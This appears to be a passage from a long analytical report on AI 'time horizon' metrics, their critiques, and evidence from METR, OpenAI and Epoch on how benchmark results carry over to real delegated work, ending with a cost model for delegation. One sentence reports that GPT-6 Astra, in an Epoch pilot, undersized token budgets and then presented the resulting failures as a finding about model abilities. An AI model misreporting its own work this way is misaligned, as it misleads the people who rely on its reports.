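Time horizons can mislead when a task's length has little to do with its difficulty, as with questions about videos. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that decline would give it a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes of video, even though it got nearly a third of the questions about the longer videos wrong. To check whether irrelevant footage was hiding the effect of length, Kwa and Cheng ran another model on 3,000 questions labeled with the length of the relevant footage. They again found little or no relationship between length and accuracy. They suspect that a question about a long video usually takes no more steps to answer than one about a short video. A person can also skip through the footage, so video length is a poor measure even of human working time.

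The values in the table are now well out of date, and many of the human completion times used to calculate them are estimates. The choice of fields is a bigger limitation. Kwa and Cheng note that the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States are management and nursing, whose main skills hardly appear in any of these benchmarks. They also expect benchmark tasks to be easier than real ones in the same field.

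The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has published newer estimates of 80% horizons for cybersecurity tasks, which involve finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which AISI published in May 2026, gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of 16 minutes. AISI estimated in November 2025 that cyber horizons were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, close to the 4.2 months it calculated from METR's software results. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted.

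AISI's absolute values are deliberately low. It limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, so that results stay comparable over time. Without this limit, the best models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. Even with it, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six tasks that take experts eight hours or more. The 16-minute figure is therefore useful for tracking growth, but it understates what an attacker with a larger token budget could do.

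Physical work is at the other extreme. Kwa puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. For much office work, the time a task takes a human may also be a poor guide to whether AI can do it. Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues, which found that human time only weakly predicted AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

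Time horizons have grown fast in several fields where a computer can score the work, but their lengths differ enormously between fields. A claim that AI "has a one-week horizon" is incomplete unless it names the field.

### Whether the exponential comes from the scale

Some critics argue that AI capability has no scale on which equal steps represent equal gains in ability. On METR's chart, Claude Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of about five hours and Claude Opus 4.6 has one of about 12. If hours measured ability directly, the seven-hour gain between them would be a greater advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5, which few people would accept.

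The critics attribute the exponential growth in time horizons to human working time, which they say rises exponentially with difficulty. A tourist with a phrase book might need an hour to write a letter that a fluent speaker writes in three minutes, but that doesn't mean the speaker knows the language 20 times as well. If each equal step in difficulty multiplies the time people need by the same factor, an AI system's horizon will grow exponentially even when its ability improves at a steady rate.

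When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of about five points corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon. A straight line on the ECI chart and an exponential on METR's can therefore describe the same progress. The ECI can't show which picture is right, because its scale depends on the assumption that benchmark scores rise with capability along a logistic curve. Epoch AI says that a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but that follows from this assumption. A different curve would change the spacing between models while keeping them in nearly the same order.

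This argument is a good reason to avoid saying that a model with twice the horizon is twice as capable. It is a much weaker objection to forecasts stated in hours, because human working time is a real quantity that employers pay for, and whether a model can complete week-long tasks is a factual question even if "ability" has no natural unit. Kwa replies along similar lines, describing the horizon as a way to convert test results into an intuitive comparison with people. He says the most important results were the growth rate and the projected date of a one-month horizon.

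The choice of scale matters more for claims that progress has sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared curves on four measures and found strong evidence of acceleration in three: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon and an index of mathematics tests. The acceleration coincided with the 2024 arrival of reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering. These models improved two to three times as fast as others. The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration.

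The agreement between the three measures would be more convincing if they tested different things, but all three rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and developers have concentrated their training. Many of the harder tests introduced since 2024 also focus on reasoning, so they may be especially sensitive to the improvements from reasoning models. Epoch AI warns that the speedup may be smaller on work that is harder to check. WeirdML is only a weak counterexample because it had just a year of data from before reasoning models.

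### What length leaves out

If a vague task and a clearly specified task each take a person two hours, AI is probably less likely to succeed at the vague one. Task length does not capture this difference. Clear tasks are also easier to score, so test authors tend to select them at every length. The resulting horizon would be too long for work in general, and adding more clear tasks would make the estimate more precise without correcting this bias.

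Nguyen and Fithian find that difficulty rises steadily with length over most of METR's range, but they assume that the suite represents real work. Their result therefore can't show how well length predicts difficulty on the vaguer tasks that METR left out.

Kwa acknowledges the omission in his note, and METR has since added some tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America reports that in one, models designed new tests of AI, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Knowing how long these tasks take would not have revealed that models do poorly on them.

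One proposed remedy is to record several features of each task and test which ones predict success. These could include the cost of the labor, the calendar time the work takes, what a customer would pay for it, and how much human guidance an AI needs when helping with it. Some proponents would make the combined cost of human and AI labor the main measure. This would allow the people being timed to use AI tools, which many programmers are now reluctant to give up for a long task. It would also give an expert's hour more weight than a beginner's.

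A portfolio of task features also has drawbacks. AI labor keeps getting cheaper, so a task's cost could halve without the task becoming any easier. Hours are attractive mainly because people understand them intuitively, and few people have the same sense of a list of five or six numbers. Features that sound sensible can also be useless. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, a job's price did not significantly predict whether a model succeeded. Researchers should probably record these features as a check on time horizons before trying to use them as a replacement.

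### Few tasks and training toward the test

Developers can lengthen a model's time horizon without improving the model much in general. Critics counted only 14 tasks in the original suite that take people one to four hours, the range that mattered for leading models during much of 2025. Most were cybersecurity challenges or machine learning problems, and METR had published descriptions of them. If a company trained its model on similar problems, even for unrelated commercial reasons, the model might solve two or three more of these tasks, which would lengthen its horizon considerably.

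A more direct worry is that models have seen the answers. In *Against the METR graph* (Transformer, January 2026), Witkin checked 35 of the 46 groups of HCAST tasks that METR used. Eleven groups had public solutions, and the tasks in another ten were public. He concludes that nearly two thirds of METR's HCAST tasks carry some risk that models encountered them in training.

When Barry left out METR's public tasks, most models' horizons changed only slightly, which suggests that memorization has had a modest effect. But this test can't detect training on similar tasks, because that would improve results on the private tasks too.

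Kwa concedes much of this point. He explains that any task a computer can score can also be used for training, and that developers train extensively on such tasks. He says it would be hard for METR to make its scored tasks more realistic than the developers' own, which it would have to do to avoid overstating the models' abilities. METR also tends to choose tasks that current models fail but might manage within a year or two, which could favor the areas where progress is fastest. The long tasks in METR's later suites reduce the effect of a few lucky gains, but they don't remove the advantage models get from training on work that computers can score.

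### Whose hours

Witkin objects mainly to the human completion times. He argues that METR recruited a small, unrepresentative group, largely through its staff's professional networks, and had only about three successful attempts per HCAST task. It paid these people $50 to $100 an hour, which rewarded them for working slowly. METR also offered bonuses for success and speed, but only the fastest person on each task received the speed bonus, so Witkin thinks most people still earned more by taking longer.

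The effect of hourly pay is hard to judge. Someone who could move on to another paid task would gain little by working slowly on the current one, and would lose any chance of the speed bonus. Witkin shows that the incentive was badly designed but does not measure how much it slowed people down.

His evidence that context affects task length is stronger. When METR had contractors repeat work that its engineers had already done on its own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. In recordings of tasks lasting 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent a quarter to three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit their answers. A task listed at five hours might therefore take an experienced insider less than an hour.

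METR agrees that its times are probably longer than an expert would need in a normal job, but argues that the comparison is fair because the agents also lack the expert's background knowledge. This is a good defense for comparing an agent with an equally uninformed person. But Witkin's criticism is correct for an employer who wants to know whether the agent can replace someone who has worked on a system for years.

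Witkin also rejects the common reply that these errors affect the level of time horizons but not their growth rate. Familiarity may save little time on a ten-second task and a great deal on a ten-hour one. If so, correcting the human times would shorten the longest horizons most and lower the estimated growth rate.

By a rough calculation, this could make growth slower than METR reported, but still very fast. Between GPT-2 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, the horizon rose from two seconds to about an hour, or nearly 11 doublings in six years. Suppose an insider would need one fifth of the listed time for the hour-long tasks but the full time for the two-second ones. That leaves about eight and a half doublings, and the doubling time rises from seven months to almost nine. With the largest gap METR measured, a factor of 18, it rises to about 11 months. Kwa also argues that errors of this kind matter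 little over such a wide range of task lengths.

The recent acceleration is less certain, because errors in estimated task times have a larger effect over a shorter period with fewer doublings. Kwa reports a concern from his colleague Tom Cunningham that if METR's estimates for the longer tasks are consistently too high or too low, METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

Witkin's objections could substantially change the growth rate in the METR graph without making the growth disappear, so his conclusion that "the METR graph cannot be saved" is too strong. But they do rule out reading the task-length axis as the working hours of a typical employee.

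### Which comparisons suit hours

Task length in hours is the best of the three measures for comparing models released several years apart on similar work, and for forecasting when models will be able to do tasks of a given size. It is also the only one that can be used to compare a model with people across different fields. A model might score 60% on a mathematics test and 40% on a computer-use test only because the second test is harder. But if its horizons are 100 minutes in mathematics and two minutes in computer use, it is much closer to human professionals in mathematics.

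The ECI or a set of ordinary benchmark scores is more useful than a time horizon for comparing two leading models released within a few months of each other. Kwa says it makes little sense to care whether a new model's horizon is 10% or 20% above the previous best, because the measurement is too imprecise. The ECI also draws on more kinds of tests, although a buyer with one use in mind would learn more from the benchmark closest to that use. When task length barely predicts success, as with questions about videos, Kwa and Cheng recommend reporting the percentage score instead.

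## How far test results carry over to real work

GPT-6 Astra completes about half of the tasks in METR's newest suite that take people a working week. An employer would want to know how often it could complete a week-long assignment from her own organization. Researchers have studied this by comparing tidy test tasks with messier ones, asking people to review work that had passed automatic tests, and timing programmers with and without AI. Most recently, they have recorded how agents do on work that somebody needed.

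### Evidence from 2025 and early 2026

Kwa and colleagues examined how messiness affected success within their own suite. They scored each of the longer tasks from 0 to 16, with one point for each feature of real work it shared, such as mistakes that are hard to undo, conditions that change while the agent is working, and information the agent has to realize it needs. Among tasks of similar length, each extra point lowered the average success rate by about 8%. But success rates rose at a similar pace in the messier and tidier halves of these tasks.

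On this evidence, progress on messier tasks follows progress on tidy ones after a delay. However, Kwa and colleagues could not check whether this pattern continues in the upper half of the messiness scale, where much professional work belongs, because the suite had no tasks there.

Automatic scoring causes a different problem, because a test checks only what its author thought to check. In a small study METR published in August 2025, an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Its code passed the projects' own tests on 38% of the tasks. METR staff reviewed the passing code and found none of it good enough to accept as submitted. Typical faults were missing tests, poor documentation and code that would be hard to maintain.

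Repairing a solution that passed the tests would take an estimated 20 to 30 minutes on average, about a third of the time an experienced developer needed for the whole task. The agent therefore finished none of the tasks, but it did much of the work on some of them.

METR followed this in March 2026 with a larger review based on SWE-bench Verified, the set of repairs to open-source software. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, judged 296 changes that agents had written for three projects. METR estimated that maintainers would reject about half of the changes that passed the benchmark's automatic tests. It adjusted this estimate because maintainers can be inconsistent or strict, and these four approved only about two thirds of a set of human-written changes that the projects had already accepted.

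The agents in this review dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, and each had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would usually get comments and revise their work. METR therefore treats the result as a warning against equating benchmark scores with usefulness, and does not claim that agents could never meet the maintainers' standard. Approval rates also rose about ten percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, though METR considered this only suggestive.

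The best-known study of this period is a randomized trial that METR ran in the first half of 2025. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks that their own open-source projects needed, averaging about two hours each. The developers had contributed to these projects for about five years on average. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI tools, mostly a code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet built in. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (95% confidence interval: about 2% to 39% longer). The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterward they still believed it had saved 20%.

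The slowdown on two-hour tasks surprised many people because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour. A time horizon measures what an agent can do alone, while the trial measured how much AI helped developers who already knew the work very well. These developers had little to learn from the tool, and they spent time writing instructions, waiting for output and correcting it. They also believed that AI had sped them up, which is a reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much it helps them.

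The 19% slowdown in METR's first trial does not describe current tools. METR began a second trial in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more). Newly recruited developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more).

METR does not consider these numbers reliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did take part told METR that they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. They probably held back the tasks on which AI helps most, so the trial would understate the speedup. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions another approach, automated analysis of transcripts from coding agents.

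### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

A company that develops AI can get cheaper evidence from records of its own staff's work with agents. OpenAI published analyses of such records in September 2026 (*Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*) and November 2026 (*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*).

OpenAI analyzed sessions in which members of its research organization had used coding agents, which are not a representative sample of research work. Its records cover most of this use, and the organization includes people who build infrastructure or manage projects as well as scientists. An AI agent judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI sorted the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would have taken. Its chart of success over time leaves out tasks with an uncertain outcome and any data point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

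These choices make the success rates less reliable than METR's. The human hours are estimates, whereas METR timed people on most of its tasks. Leaving out uncertain outcomes probably also raises the success rate, since it is easier to confirm that a program runs than that a research plan is good. The remaining tasks are likely to be those most like benchmark tasks. However, they are all tasks that staff wanted done, and such tasks usually come with some context missing.

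The September analysis found that success rates generally rose between January and July across several levels of difficulty. But over the previous six months, a person had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. An intervention doesn't necessarily mean that the agent was failing, because a researcher may step in after changing her mind about what she wants.

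In November, OpenAI reported success without any human intervention, which is closer to what METR measures. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the figures, which OpenAI calculated with an updated method:

| Estimated human time | Unassisted success, March 2026 | Unassisted success, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

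Success doubled on the shorter tasks and nearly tripled on the longer ones in seven months. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they gave agents during this time, so better models may not account for all the increase.

Success rates varied widely by type of work. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded without help on an estimated 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, and on 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users. The lower figure is for programming, the kind of work on which models do best in METR's tests. Serving code has to be fast and reliable and work with a large existing system, and self-contained test tasks rarely have all these requirements. The two kinds of tasks may also differ in length. Even so, an average success rate for "AI research" would be a poor guide for a manager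 deciding which of these jobs to give to agents.

OpenAI's claims about what its agents can do sound more impressive than these percentages. In September, the company announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, which it defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is consistent with its November figures, because an agent can complete some multi-day tasks and still fail most four-to-eight-hour tasks when nobody helps it. But the announcement does not mean that agents reliably finish multi-day assignments.

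Other evidence from inside OpenAI does not depend on the classifier. Several teams held office hours to help researchers fix broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Posts also declined in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions. Agents seem to have replaced at least some of the help that colleagues gave with this kind of troubleshooting.

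According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), researchers interviewed by OpenAI criticized the agents' judgment and complained of "AI slop". They said the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra came from people, but that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce important insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas. In a survey of 101 staff, the median respondent said they would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep access to the best agents for three months. Given the 2025 trial's results, such answers are weak evidence of time saved, but they suggest that an agent that fails most long tasks alone can still be valuable to someone who is ready to step in.

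### Work that colleagues have to accept

OpenAI counted a task as a success if a classifier judged it complete. Epoch AI applied a stricter test by asking whether it would accept the same work from an employee. In February 2026, its researcher Anson Ho tried to automate his own job, and AI failed every task. Hong and two colleagues then extended the experiment to other jobs at the organization. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the team gave six models 11 realistic tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The models had to find the relevant context and use tools, as an employee would.

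Epoch scored the models' work against lists of requirements that it would also apply to human work. A score of 100% means that Epoch could hand the task over to a model. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected every output or sent it back for revision. The outcome was the same with newer models in Hong's November round.

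Models may meet a job's easy requirements and miss the hard ones, so a score of 65% does not mean that two thirds of the job is ready for automation. For example, models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments someone could run. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too small a token budget, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities, which someone who read only the write-up might have believed. When Fable 5.1 was asked to design a graphic in Epoch's style and given many examples, it produced a cluttered chart, whereas Epoch's own designer made a simple one.

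Hong and colleagues also removed a basic charting task from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work, which is good evidence that success on a test task can carry over to real use. But removing the task also makes the overall result harder to interpret. If Epoch removes each task once models can do it, models will always fail the tasks that remain. The trial therefore shows that important parts of the work are still beyond current models, but it is harder to infer what share of Epoch's work they could take over. Eleven tasks at one research organization would be too few to estimate that share anyway.

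The models did better on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worse where they had to use judgment or pick up a pattern from examples. METR found a similar split when Kinniment and colleagues added judgment tasks to the November update. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful but did see progress. According to Newsroom America, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar".

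Training methods are a likely cause of the gap between test results and real work. Developers train models heavily on work that a computer can score, largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens the behavior that led to success. This method is much harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where it may take months to find out whether the choice was good, and experts may disagree even then. If this is the main cause, the gap will be widest in jobs where success is slow or difficult to check.

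### Naam's comparison

The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026) that agents' horizons on real work are many times shorter than those forecasters infer from benchmarks, and are growing much more slowly.

Naam compares horizons at an 80% success rate. For real work, he uses OpenAI's internal data and similar data from Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon (the technical document that accompanies the model). For benchmarks, he uses horizons inferred from models' ECI scores, based on the past relationship between those scores and METR's measured horizons. This gives estimates for models that METR has not measured or that are too strong for its older suites.

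Naam matched each company's real-work data with the ECI scores of the models involved and inferred horizons 33 times as long as the internal one at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. The original AI 2027 scenario, a widely read forecast of very rapid AI progress, gave ratios of 111 for OpenAI and 114 for Google. A third comparison used the best models' estimated horizon on September 1, 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. These last ratios imply internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

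Naam writes that METR and the forecasters built their models before anyone had published data of this kind, but he thinks the new data should now replace the extrapolations. He reports that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than either AI 2027 or the extended METR trend would have predicted.

The ratios of 33 and 41 are much better evidence than those of 133 and 177 because they use the same models on both sides of the comparison. The larger ratios compare work done with one set of models against an estimate for the best available models. That estimate, an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, also looks too high. METR's 50% horizons have usually been four to six times as long as its 80% horizons, so the estimate would imply a 50% horizon of well over 100 hours, but METR measured about 40 hours for leading models in November. The smaller ratios imply an 80% horizon of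 between six and seven hours, and therefore a 50% horizon of roughly 25 to 40 hours, which is close to what METR measured for GPT-6 Astra.

### Objections to the comparison

One of three objections Naam lists from critics is that the ECI may not be the right index for inferring a time horizon. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 170 on the mathematics version of the index and 164 on the software version. If about five points on either version corresponded to a doubling of METR's horizon, as they did on the overall index at its launch, the horizon inferred from mathematics would be 2.3 times as long as the one inferred from software. An error of this size would explain only a small part of a 33-fold gap.

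Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies in the comparison. Naam uses hardly any Anthropic data because the company has not published comparable figures, which he criticizes. Anthropic did publish an estimate, according to The Rundown AI, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and Claude itself gave some of the ratings. This measure of supervised work is too different from unassisted success at OpenAI to be compared with it.

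Anthropic's models would have to be about 25 ECI points ahead to account for a factor of 33. That is more than the entire gain from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, and benchmarks don't show a lead nearly that large. Mantell and Stewart put Gemini 4 Argon level with Claude Fable 5.1 in October, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Lee puts Fable 5.1 three points ahead of GPT-6 Astra on software, which is worth a factor of about 1.5. The same two models tied when Epoch AI gave them the same real work. Anthropic's staff may still get more from agents than their competitors do, because they have better tools or more experience, but nobody outside the company can yet check this.

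The third objection, that some of the delegated tasks are impossible, is much more serious. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a fault that lies in someone else's system, or to improve a result that cannot be improved, and a person would fail at these tasks too. METR's tasks rarely have this problem because people have completed most of them. The effect can be very large at an 80% success rate, because if a fifth of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent could not do better than 80%.

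We can roughly estimate how much this matters by fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's two success rates, treating every task in the shorter group as about 2.8 hours long and every task in the longer group as about 5.7 hours long. The table gives the resulting horizons, first counting every failure against the agent, and then assuming, only for illustration, that 15% of the tasks were impossible.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
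|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon, all failures counted | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon, all failures counted | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 50% horizon, 15% of tasks impossible | 1 hour 5 minutes | 3 hours 31 minutes | 4 months |
| 80% horizon, 15% of tasks impossible | 17 minutes | 34 minutes | 7 months |

With all failures counted, the October 80% horizon of 16 minutes is close to Naam's 12, and it grew very slowly, as he says. But this result is fragile, because both success rates come from tasks of two to eight hours and the curve has to be extended a long way down to reach 16 minutes. Assuming that a modest share of the tasks are impossible doubles the October horizon and shortens its doubling time from 19 months to seven. The 50% horizon depends much less on this assumption, because OpenAI's tasks are about that long. Its doubling time is four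 or five months with or without it, not far from METR's 3.6 months.

Naam's claim about slow growth is therefore much weaker than his claim about the size of the gap. Agents' reliability on short real tasks may be improving slowly, which would matter to an employer who needs work done right four times out of five. But establishing this would require measuring success on short tasks directly.

### Selection and the choice of hours

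Staff choose which tasks to delegate, and this could bias the comparison in either direction. People tend to give agents the work they expect them to do well, so agents would probably do worse on a random sample of everything a researcher does. High-level planning, for example, made up only a tiny part of the text that OpenAI's agents produced. For the level of the horizon, the gap is therefore probably wider across all research work than for delegated tasks.

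The effect on growth is harder to predict. If a researcher learns that agents are good at finding faults in data files and bad at designing experiments, and changes what she delegates, her agents' success rate will rise even if the models stay the same. But if a new model impresses her, she may give it harder assignments with vaguer instructions, and her success rate may stay flat even though the model is much better. OpenAI reports that staff increasingly delegate higher-level and longer tasks. Sorting tasks by estimated hours removes part of this effect, but it would not capture a shift from clear three-hour tasks to vague ones.

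The companies could separate these effects by giving old and new models the same delegated tasks. They could also pick tasks at random from a researcher's whole week, including those she would have done herself.

The largest uncertainty may be whether the classifier estimates how long a task would take an insider or a newcomer. METR's times come from people new to a project, while a researcher at OpenAI knows the company's code. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as insiders. If the classifier estimates insiders' times and the same ratio applies, the October 50% horizon of 2 hours 13 minutes corresponds to between 11 and 40 hours for a newcomer. The upper end matches GPT-6 Astra's horizon on METR's suite.

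Much of the apparent gap could therefore come from whose time is used to measure task length. An agent might do almost as well on OpenAI's tasks as on METR's if both would take a newcomer the same time. But the two-hour horizon would still be the relevant one for an employer comparing the agent with her experienced staff.

### The size of the gap

Based on the hours as published, agents at OpenAI had a 50% horizon on delegated work roughly 10 to 20 times shorter than the 40 hours that METR measured for leading models. The gap is about 10 times after allowing for some impossible tasks, and about 20 times otherwise. At 80% success the gap is less certain, at roughly 15 to 40 times. Part of the gap may arise because OpenAI's staff also use models weaker than GPT-6 Astra. The evidence does not support a gap of 100 times or more for the same models.

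The gap does not appear to be closing. Between March and October, the 50% horizon in OpenAI's data became about three times as long, while a horizon that doubled every 3.6 months would have become nearly four times as long. The gap therefore either stayed about the same or widened slightly. This fits the earlier finding that success rises at a similar pace on messy and tidy tasks, and METR's tentative finding that maintainers' approval rises a little more slowly than test scores. At 80% success the gap probably widened, but the amount depends heavily on how many tasks were impossible.

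Agents can still improve quickly at real work if the gap between test results and real work stays constant. A factor of 10 to 20 is three and a half to just over four doublings. If the 50% horizon on delegated work keeps doubling every four or five months, agents at OpenAI would complete half of week-long delegated tasks without help about 14 to 21 months after October 2026. Applying METR's chart directly to such work would put a forecast off by one to two years, but dismissing the chart because of the gap would probably lead to a larger error.

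This forecast covers only the kind of work that AI researchers already delegate and whose outcome a classifier can confirm. There is not yet a trend to extrapolate for work that depends on judgment. According to Newsroom America, Matt Putz, who worked on METR's November update, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

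## What a task done at a given reliability is worth

An agent that often fails can still be worth using, as the survey of OpenAI's staff suggested. Whether delegating a task saves money depends on how long a person would take, how often the agent succeeds, what the agent costs to run, and how long someone needs to check its work.

### When delegation saves money

Suppose a task takes a person T hours at a wage of w dollars an hour. An agent attempts it at a running cost of c and succeeds with probability p. Someone then spends v hours checking the result, and if the agent has failed, a person does the whole task from the beginning. The expected cost of delegating is:

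c + v·w + (1 − p)·T·w

Without the agent, the task costs T·w. The expected saving is the difference between the two, p·T·w − c − v·w, so delegation pays when:

p·T·w > c + v·w

Suppose an agent costs $20 to run and succeeds half the time at a task that would take a person four hours at $100 an hour. On average, it saves $200 of labor, before the costs of running it and checking its work. If checking takes half an hour, it costs $50, and the employer saves an average of $130 per task. If checking takes two hours, it costs $200, and the employer loses an average of $20.

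Delegation would break even at a success rate of 17.5% with half an hour of checking, and at 55% with two hours. The longest task worth delegating can therefore be longer or shorter than the agent's 50% horizon. Suppose running the agent costs 3% of a person's wages for the task, and checking takes 20% of the time the person would need to do it. Delegation then breaks even at 23% success. An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would reach that rate on tasks of about 160 hours, if METR's curve holds that far with a β of 0.6. If checking takes 60% of the time instead, the longest task worth delegating is about 22 hours.

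The formula undervalues agents whose failed work is still useful. If repairing failed work takes a third as long as doing the whole task, as in METR's 2025 review of agents' code, the saving with half an hour of checking rises from $130 to about $263. Even an agent that never produced acceptable work would save almost $200. But v has to include the time people spend writing instructions and waiting, which helped make developers slower in METR's first trial.

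*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) applied the same formula to professional tasks from 44 occupations. On average, a task took an expert 404 minutes and cost $361 in wages, while reviewing a model's output took 109 minutes and cost $86. Running GPT-5 cost about 1/474 as much as the expert. But expert graders preferred its work to a professional's on only 39% of tasks, and with the cost of reviewing every output and redoing the rest included, GPT-5 reduced the total cost by a factor of only 1.18. GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of comparisons, increased the total cost. These results cover models available in 2025, and the calculation counts every lost comparison as a failure, although graders considered many of the losing outputs acceptable.

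### Trying again

If an agent fails and another attempt costs little, an employer could run the agent again. METR's (2026) review of ways to measure agents' abilities describes cost-of-pass, a measure by Erol and colleagues that divides the cost of one attempt by its probability of success. In the four-hour example, each success costs $40, or $140 if someone spends half an hour checking each attempt.

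The measure assumes that every attempt at a task is equally likely to succeed, even after earlier failures. That was not true of GPT-5, which always succeeded on about a third of METR's tasks near its horizon and always failed on another third. Suppose an agent with this pattern succeeds half the time on the remaining third. After one failure, a second attempt has only a one in six chance of success, because two thirds of the tasks it fails the first time are ones it always fails. The second attempt would save about $67 of labor on average but cost $70 to run and check. If attempts were independent, it would save $200 on average.

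Choosing which tasks to delegate helps more than trying again. If a manager could recognize the third of tasks that the agent always fails and give those to a person, the agent would succeed on 75% of the rest. The employer would save $460 on every three tasks, compared with $390 from delegating all three to the agent.

### Errors that checking misses

So far, checking has caught every failure. Let m be the share of failures that it misses, and L the damage from each missed failure, on top of the cost of redoing the work once someone discovers the problem. The expected saving is then:

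p·T·w − c − v·w − (1 − p)·m·L

In the four-hour example with half an hour of checking, suppose the checker misses 5% of failures. One delegated task in 40 then goes wrong without anyone noticing. The employer loses the whole $130 saving if each missed failure does $5,200 of damage. If the task is a change to a payment system and a missed failure costs $1 million, the expected loss is $25,000 per task, far more than the $400 in wages.

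People make mistakes too, so a fair comparison would subtract the expected damage of human errors. The agent's errors matter more when they are more frequent, more damaging or harder to notice. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their cost estimates leave out catastrophic mistakes. They had other experts rate GPT-5's losing outputs, and about 3% of the ratings were "catastrophic", a category for work such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. By their averages, GPT-5 saved about $54 per task. If reviewers missed one in ten of the catastrophic outputs, about $30,000 of damage from each missed output would cancel the saving.

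More careful checking reduces m but increases v. For some work, the only way to be sure of an answer is to do the task again, which removes the benefit of delegating it. The employer then needs an agent reliable enough to use without checking. If a full check costs $50 and a failure does $2,500 of damage, skipping the check saves money only when the agent fails less than 2% of the time. In its January 2026 note, METR gives a similar figure, at least 98% success, for some tasks where reliability is critical and checking is difficult.

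A small improvement near 100% can be worth far more than the same improvement in the middle of the range. In the four-hour example, raising the success rate from 40% to 45% saves $20 of labor on average, and so does raising it from 95% to 100%. But an agent known to succeed every time also makes the $50 check unnecessary and removes the risk of a missed failure.

### Horizons at higher reliability

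An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours reaches 98% reliability only on far shorter tasks. How much shorter depends on the curve used to calculate it. On METR's logistic curve with a β of 0.6, the agent's 80% horizon is about eight hours and its 98% horizon is about 27 minutes.

The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler model. He assumed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate then falls like the amount of a radioactive substance, and the 50% horizon *h* is its half-life. For a task of length *t*:

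p = 0.5^(t/h)

If long tasks are chains of smaller ones and an agent cannot recover from failing any of them, doubling a task's length squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of doing Monday's work correctly would have a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's. Under the same assumptions, an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have an 80% horizon of about 13 hours and a 98% horizon of about 70 minutes.

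Ord abandoned the constant rate in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, because of a reanalysis by Hamilton (2026). Hamilton used a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying survival times, which allows the failure rate to change:

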